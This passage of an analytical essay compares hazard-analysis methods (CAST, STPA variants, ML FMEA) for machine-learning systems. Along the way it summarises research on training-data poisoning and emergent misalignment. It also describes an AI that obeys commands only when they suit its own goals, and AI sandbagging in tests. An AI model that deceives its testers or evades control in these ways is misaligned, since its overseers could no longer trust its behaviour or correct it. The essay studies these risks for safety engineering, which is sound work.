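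In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere studied how many poisoned documents an attack needs. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of documents needed stayed nearly the same, although the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Applying the result to models with many more than 13 billion parameters would be an extrapolation.

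This makes spot checks less useful as data sets grow. Suppose 100 poisoned documents (an invented number) are enough, and a reviewer reads 10,000 random documents. In a collection of one million, the reviewer has a 63% chance of reading at least one poisoned document. In a collection of 43 million, the chance is about 2%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the document as poisoned.

Poisoning is an outside disturbance to the training loop, but the curator's process model can contribute to the loss. A curator who believes that a tiny share of bad data can't matter has less reason to check where the documents came from.

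In the Software Engineering Institute's slides from March 2026, Walsh and colleagues name poisoned training data as one of three openings for attack that conventional control systems lack, alongside malicious prompts and visual patterns that fool image recognition. They also describe a wargame about drones guarding a military base, in which the defenders used the security version of STPA and the attackers used a modified form of it. The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly.

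None of the 20 attacks listed in the slides poisons training data. The closest one corrupts an AI agent's memory while the agent is in use. The control diagram includes the computer vision model that detects intruders, but not the people who trained it or the source of its images. A poisoned image set would therefore enter from outside the diagram, and the defenders could not assign any controller to stop it.

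Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. This is plausible for training data, because a record of where each document came from could expose a careless supplier as well as a hostile one. The record would not help if the curators trusted a source that an attacker had altered.

### How well curators can predict the effects

Most of these experiments also contain evidence that curation works. Training on insecure code made the model write insecure code, and training on correct advice on the same subjects did not cause broad misalignment. In a simpler test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals, so they had chosen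 which of the two habits it kept. Curators can often foresee how data will change a model's behaviour on the task in the examples, but they predict effects on other subjects much less reliably.

Better feedback could partly make up for designers' failure to foresee these effects. Wang and colleagues found that one of the internal patterns linked to misalignment became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test still gave a misalignment score of zero. A team that monitored the pattern could have investigated before the answers got worse. However, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for, and they caution that an unknown problem would be harder to find.

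In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict differences in its alignment scores afterwards. A second paper on adding instructions to training data, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that in a toy setting an instruction's effect on the model before training predicted its effect in training. Engineers could use such a check to compare several instructions without training a model on each.

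Predictions about the effects of training data have to be specific to the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced emergent misalignment to individual training examples. The examples identified as harmful were broadly the same across models, but the most influential ones varied with the model's family and size. A curator who removed the worst examples for one model could leave in some of the worst for its successor, so a data set that passed its checks may need new checks when the company changes the base model.

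## What the extensions add to STAMP's list of causes

The standard STAMP list of causes has no entry for a preference hidden in lists of numbers. Some researchers who include AI in a control structure have proposed their own categories. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents the DeepSTPA categories, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents the PHASE categories. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of AI-related causes for use with STPA.

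The analyses also differ in where they put the data, which affects what an investigator would count as a fault in it.

| Analysis | Method | Place of the data | Upstream controllers | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care algorithm | CAST | Feedback to the engineers (the likeliest reading of the diagram) | Engineers; administrators who approve the model | Training as a single step, approval, use |
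| DeepSTPA | STPA | Message between stages, drawn as a control action | Developers | Data or environment preparation, training, evaluation, deployment |
| PHASE, sepsis alarm | STPA | Controlled process in one diagram, input in the next | Data teams, database manager, data scientists | Data collection, development, use |
| Aerospace report tool | STPA | Controlled process, from which somebody removes bad inputs | Model developer and others | Input preparation, tuning, evaluation, use |
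| ChatGPT update | CAST | Users' ratings are part of the reward and part of the trial results | Training engineers, evaluation managers, release approvers | Reward design, training, evaluation, release, use |
| Barrett and colleagues' table | STPA | Outside the diagram | None | Operation, with some rows on deployment |

None of these analyses treats a data set as a controller, but they disagree about where it belongs in the control structure, and each placement raises different questions. If the insurance claims behind the care algorithm are feedback, for example, they gave the engineers a wrong picture of illness, and the investigator looks for a second measurement that could have corrected it. If the claims are a controlled process, somebody should have kept them within a constraint, such as equal labels for equally ill patients, and the investigator asks who set that constraint. If they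 are a message, one team passed on spending records that the next team took for records of need, and the investigator asks what the two teams told each other. All three sets of questions are reasonable, so an investigator with time could draw the claims in all three ways.

DeepSTPA's version needs the most care because Qi and colleagues use the same solid arrow for human commands, messages and data. Passing a folder of images from one team to another doesn't by itself constrain anyone, so the arrow doesn't show whether the sender had any authority over the receiver.

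### Qualifiers, factors and types

A proposed category is new if no standard class covers the condition it describes. A category that isn't new would still be worth adding if the standard class covering its condition led investigators to look in the wrong place.

DeepSTPA's four qualifiers (wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed) describe what was wrong with an action, not why it happened, so they add no new causes to STAMP's list. Qi and colleagues don't claim to add any. They accept STPA's four forms of unsafe control action as complete and put the qualifiers under one of them. "Perturbed" comes closest to a cause, but STAMP already includes outside disturbances.

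The comparison of ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA lists hardware and software as the causal factors that ordinary STPA finds, and adds "ML Model" for DeepSTPA. The list for ordinary STPA is incomplete, because the method also covers wrong beliefs and poor coordination among people. "ML Model" is a vague description of where to look for a cause. It would group faults in the braking agent, which is a controller, with faults in the pedestrian detector, which works as a sensor, even though the first belong under control algorithm and the second under feedback.

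DeepSTPA's causal scenarios for the gap in the brake's action values look more like new causes, but three of the four fit standard classes once the optimiser counts as a controller:

- Sparse rewards mean that the optimiser gets feedback too rarely.
- A poor balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones is a flaw in the control algorithm.
- Poor sample efficiency, the need for a very large number of examples, is also a flaw in the control algorithm, which makes poor use of its feedback.
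- Inadequate generalisation means that the agent does worse in situations outside its training. That restates the problem and still needs a cause.

PHASE's categories mostly fit STAMP's standard list of causes too. Its three types of unsafe control action mix descriptions with explanations, and the explanations (a misunderstanding, poor coordination) are already on the list. Rismani and colleagues use causes from the list to trace how the sepsis alarm could contribute to a wrong diagnosis. If the training data lacked a relevant condition, they look for a missing feedback loop between the data team and the model team. They treat a deficiency in training as an inadequate control algorithm, and a physician's failure to understand the alarm as a wrong process model. The one class they call unique to AI covers capabilities that change faster than the safeguards.

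### A table of causes for AI in operation

Barrett and colleagues wrote their paper for an AI governance taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a British organisation, to help people who run systems that contain AI find ways they could lose control of them. Their model is a single loop in which human controllers act on a process with an AI inside it. Each row of their table describes one way this loop can fail, under eight headings. One row reads roughly as follows.

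| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lifecycle phase | Operations |
| Hazard | The system does not meet a safety constraint |
| Control action | Continue to run the AI, or switch it off |
| Loss scenario type | Unsafe control action |
| Loss scenario subtype | The controller does not provide the action, or provides it for the wrong length of time |
| Causal factor type | Failure of the controller's process model |
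| Description | The AI's goals differ from the ones its designers intended and its controller assumes, and it obeys commands only when they suit those goals |
| AI characteristics | Outer misalignment (the training objective differs from what the designers wanted), agency, situational awareness |

An analyst who starts from a hazard reads the row from top to bottom. Barrett and colleagues also include a version in reverse order for people who write rules for AI and want to know what a characteristic such as deception could lead to.

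Most of the table's headings come from STPA. The additions are the lifecycle phase and the AI characteristics, and neither is a class of cause. The phase records when something went wrong. It could still help trace a fault back into training, since the permitted entries include design, development and system updates. However, every completed row is marked either "operations" or "operations/deployment". Barrett and colleagues deliberately limited this first version to operation. They also left out systems that alter their own training or architecture, groups of interacting AI agents, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. A labelling error could enter this table only as something the operators later did not know about the AI.

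The column for AI characteristics is more useful but uneven. Deception and changes through model updates are good prompts for an analyst, but the column also lists "human error", the slow pace of regulation and a lack of power to enforce a decision, which are characteristics of people and institutions.

### A requirement made of examples

Three features of learned components are more plausibly new causes. The first is that engineers often convey a requirement only through examples or a proxy label. The lander's investigators could point to where a requirement was missing from a document, but a training set is incomplete only relative to a list of conditions the model should handle, and often nobody has written that list. The National Academies identify the need for better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap, so an investigator may find that the engineers had no good way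 to write the missing requirement.

Testing may not expose the problem either. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the controller believes that training optimised the AI for one goal when the reward specified a slightly different one, and no test distinguishes the two. If two rules for detecting pedestrians disagree on one road image in 1,000, for example, a test set of 1,000 random road images has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing none on which they disagree.

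One argument against treating proxies as a new kind of cause is that people have always used them to give each other requirements. Staff at a call centre that rewards short calls may hang up on customers with difficult problems. In STAMP terms, the managers wrongly believed that short calls meant good service, and nobody told them otherwise. Engineers who choose a bad proxy label make the same mistake. Walsh and Schulker also found the care algorithm's cost label with ordinary CAST, which is some evidence that investigators don't need an extra category for proxies.

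### Capabilities nobody measured

PHASE's class of evolving capabilities may also add to STAMP's list of causes. Rismani and colleagues argue that traditional STPA doesn't normally consider changes in capability because analysts apply it to systems with fixed capabilities. Barrett and colleagues describe a related case, in which the controller underestimates an AI and relies on safeguards meant for a weaker one. The AI may have gained an unexpected ability or deliberately underperformed in tests (sandbagging).

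Abilities that the analysts don't know about are a serious difficulty for STPA. The analysts' list will leave out the hazards these abilities create, and no controller will be responsible for them, so the analysts will have the same wrong process model that they are supposed to find. The difficulty is smaller in CAST, because the accident has usually revealed the ability. The investigator can then ask why nobody had measured it, which is the same question as why nobody tested ChatGPT for flattery.

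A capability that nobody intended or measured does not seem to be a cause unique to AI, since the changed catalyst at Moerdijk also had one. Leveson's list covers this with a wrong process model and a change in the controlled process. Barrett and colleagues cite her observation that control often degrades because people's process models no longer match a process that has changed. They also point out that analysts have applied STPA to whole organisations, whose staff learn new skills all the time.

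Even sandbagging has a precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. In both cases the feedback is misleading because the product behaves differently under test. But people wrote Volkswagen's software to do this, whereas a model might develop the behaviour in training without anybody wanting it. That difference affects the remedy, because an investigator can question the programmers but has nobody to question about behaviour that emerged in training.

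### Effects that reading the data can't reveal

The remaining candidate is a training effect that nobody can see in the data. In subliminal learning, the lists of numbers that passed on a preference did much less to a different base model, so the effect depended on the base model as well as the lists. An investigator who treats such a case as a wrong input will inspect the data, find nothing wrong with them and may clear the people who supplied them.

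Leveson designed STAMP to explain accidents in which every part is sound but the combination is dangerous. Examining training data alone can't reveal this kind of danger, so a curator also has to know which model will learn from the data. An investigator can therefore describe the fault in terms STAMP already has, as a wrong process model and missing feedback about where the data came from and how the trained model behaves.

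Barrett and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a failure during operation. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages, and the operators add a keyword to its instructions. Although the keyword itself is harmless, the operators can't predict how it will interact with what the agent has already learned, so the agent might flag far too many messages or become less accurate overall. Barrett and colleagues list this among the controller's failures, without adding a new class of cause.

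Standard STAMP classes cover all three candidates, but the last still has the strongest case for a separate entry, because the obvious reading of its standard class leads an investigator to look in the wrong place. An entry such as "effect of the data on this particular base model" would direct the investigator to the combination of data and base model.

### Two broad classes or many narrow ones

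The conservative position is that a wrong process model and missing feedback are enough to explain the accidents. In each of the three cases, somebody believed something false about the learned component and got no feedback that would have corrected it. Hospitals and airlines already use STAMP's shorter list, and with it they can compare accidents that involve AI with accidents that don't. The shorter list also discourages investigators from blaming something mysterious about AI for an ordinary management failure.

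The two classes fit almost any accident, which limits their usefulness. At least seven rows of Barrett and colleagues' table list the same type of cause, a flaw in the controller's process model. In one of these rows, the AI ignores a command because it is pursuing other goals. In another, it ignores a command because it recognises, as its controller does not, that obeying would break a safety constraint. The controller should restrict the AI in the first case and withdraw the command in the second, but investigators who stopped at "wrong process model" wouldn't know which to recommend.

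Separate categories would help mainly as prompts, which is how Barrett and colleagues intend their rows to serve analysts who already use STPA. According to Hong and colleagues, people who build machine learning products seldom try to anticipate hazards. Many who start will therefore be new to hazard analysis, and a beginner is unlikely to get from "missing feedback" to "nobody tested the model on subjects outside its training data" without help.

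Applying the roughly two dozen rows of Barrett and colleagues' table to each of the 13 control structures in the analysis of the Aerospace report tool would give about 300 combinations to consider, many of them variants of the same problem. It would be more practical to record findings under the standard classes and use the new categories as questions within them. For instance, an investigator could ask what the team believed about the base model under "process model", and whether any test could have distinguished the goal from its proxy under "feedback".

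### Lists of steps without control loops

Some safety engineers analyse the pipeline with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) instead of drawing controllers. In this older method, a team lists the ways each part of a design could fail. A process FMEA does the same for the steps of a process, such as those on a production line. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies process FMEA to machine learning. They work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

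Their pipeline has 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the released model. They list 37 potential failures in it, each with at least one possible remedy. For example, if data collection takes too long, the model may learn from the wrong season, so the request should state the season and time of day. If a model learns while in use, it may learn something that nobody has validated, and the remedy is to switch off such learning. This is a blunt way to deal with changing capabilities, but it would work for changes that come from learning in use.

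Some of the remedies fit their paired causes badly. The remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to tune the settings, which could leave the team still using the wrong algorithm. The remedy for inadequate features (the quantities that engineers calculate from raw data for a model to use) is to document the changes made to the data.

The method also ranks the failures by a risk priority number, which the team gets by multiplying its ratings of each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The form has a column for the person who owns each corrective action. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the completed table after a failure in the field to check whether the team had neglected something in the pipeline, and an accident investigator could use it the same way.

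Labelling was not one of the 11 steps, although the HAZOP-based method that Qi and colleagues published in 2022 lists labelling mistakes as a cause of low accuracy. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) covers labelling with a new step for constructing the ground truth (the answers that count as correct) or the reward signal. It also adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. This brings the method closer to STPA, which also starts with those hazards.

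Another approach is to analyse the data set directly for hazards, as *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets* (Carter et al., 2023) suggests. This can be done before anybody has trained a model. But whether a data set is hazardous depends on what the model is for and which base model learns from the data, so the analysts need to know both.

### One biased label, two methods

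The water company that predicts pump failures from repair records alone is a good test of both approaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts, Hill and Harbour, each have 1,000 pumps, of which 100 fail every year. Residents report 90 of the failures in Hill and 40 in Harbour, and crews repair only the reported pumps. The model learns a failure rate of 9% for Hill and 4% for Harbour, so the company replaces pumps mainly in Hill. Then a worn pump fails in Harbour, and a hospital loses its water.

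With the original ML FMEA, several rows come close to the fault:

- The advice to consult experts about data requests could bring in a crew member who knows how repairs start.
- The search for anomalies finds nothing, because every repair took place and the records are in order.
- Cleaning noisy labels doesn't help much, because the labels are wrong in a consistent way.
- The call for an independent test set would expose the fault only if the new set did not come from repair records.

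In the 2026 version, the fault clearly belongs in the step on ground truth. At this step, the team has to ask whether a repair is the same thing as a failure. It can then record the fault, a remedy and an owner.

The risk priority number is less reliable because the team's beliefs affect it. Suppose two teams rate the fault on scales from 1 to 10, where a high detection rating means the fault is hard to detect.

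| Team | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the repair records | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Has talked to the repair crews | 9 | 8 | 9 | 648 |

The team that trusts the repair records gives the fault a low priority because it holds the same false belief that caused the fault. In 2026, Schmitt and colleagues introduced rating criteria tailored to machine learning, which should reduce disagreement over what the numbers mean. But the criteria don't provide the information about the repair records that the team lacks.

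A CAST investigator would write the inadequate control action as follows: *The engineers provide repair records as the label for failure when residents of the two districts report failures at different rates.* The investigator then asks why this seemed reasonable. The engineers may have treated repairs as equivalent to failures, and their test scores, from the same records, supported that assumption. The crews may have known about the unreported failures but had no contact with the engineers. Managers may have rejected pump sensors because of the cost. A list of pipeline steps has no obvious place for the crews or the managers, since neither carries out a step.

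The control diagram also shows that the model affects its own future labels. If the company sends inspectors to the pumps with the highest predicted risk, the inspectors will go mostly to Hill. They might find the ten unreported failures there and none in Harbour. Next year's records would show 100 failures in Hill and 40 in Harbour, and retraining on them would make the model more biased. The ML FMEA recommends collecting feedback on predictions and outcomes, but in this case that feedback would consist of these same records.

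CAST doesn't come with a list of common machine learning mistakes, so an investigator who has never trained a model might not think to ask where the labels or the test set came from. It also doesn't rank the faults it finds. An investigator could therefore use the ML FMEA's table to find the step where something went wrong and CAST to explain why people carried out that step as they did.

Neither method measures the bias. To measure it, the company would have to inspect some pumps regardless of complaints. If it followed a random sample of 200 Harbour pumps for a year, it should expect about 20 failures, compared with the 8 predicted from the repair records.

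### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from people who applied their own method to an example they had chosen. Barrett and colleagues report that their table was straightforward to apply to the intelligence agency they had invented, and that many rows were relevant. They also state that they did not compare their table with other frameworks. Rismani and colleagues tried PHASE in a graduate course, which could show whether newcomers can follow the guide, but not whether it finds more hazards than ordinary STPA. Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA that covered only an emergency brake's sensors, controller and actuators. They write that their more comprehensive results are unsurprising because they modelled more control actions.

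The evidence for the ML FMEA is similar. The original paper leaves a proof of concept to future work. The 2026 paper calls the method "proven" and illustrates the new steps with self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. Use in real projects is stronger evidence than an invented example, but it doesn't show what another method would have found in the same projects.

*Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event* (2026) offers a closer comparison. In a project sponsored by the US Food and Drug Administration, Thomas, Harrington and Leveson applied CAST to an event at a respected US medical centre that had already been the subject of a root cause analysis, and compared the findings. The paper's subtitle refers to software design that hid the most influential clinical cue. Using one event for both methods is better than using separate examples. But CAST's own developers did the second analysis,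 and a second look at an accident often turns up something new whatever the method. Because the study compares CAST with root cause analysis, it also can't show whether extra categories for machine learning improve CAST.

Researchers could test that directly by giving an accident file with a known hidden cause, such as the complaints behind the pump repairs, to teams with and without the extra prompts. If the prompts raised the share of teams that find the cause from 50% to 80%, a large effect, the researchers would need about 39 teams in each group to detect it by the usual standards (80% power at the 5% significance level). They could use fewer teams if each file contained several hidden causes and they counted how many each team found.
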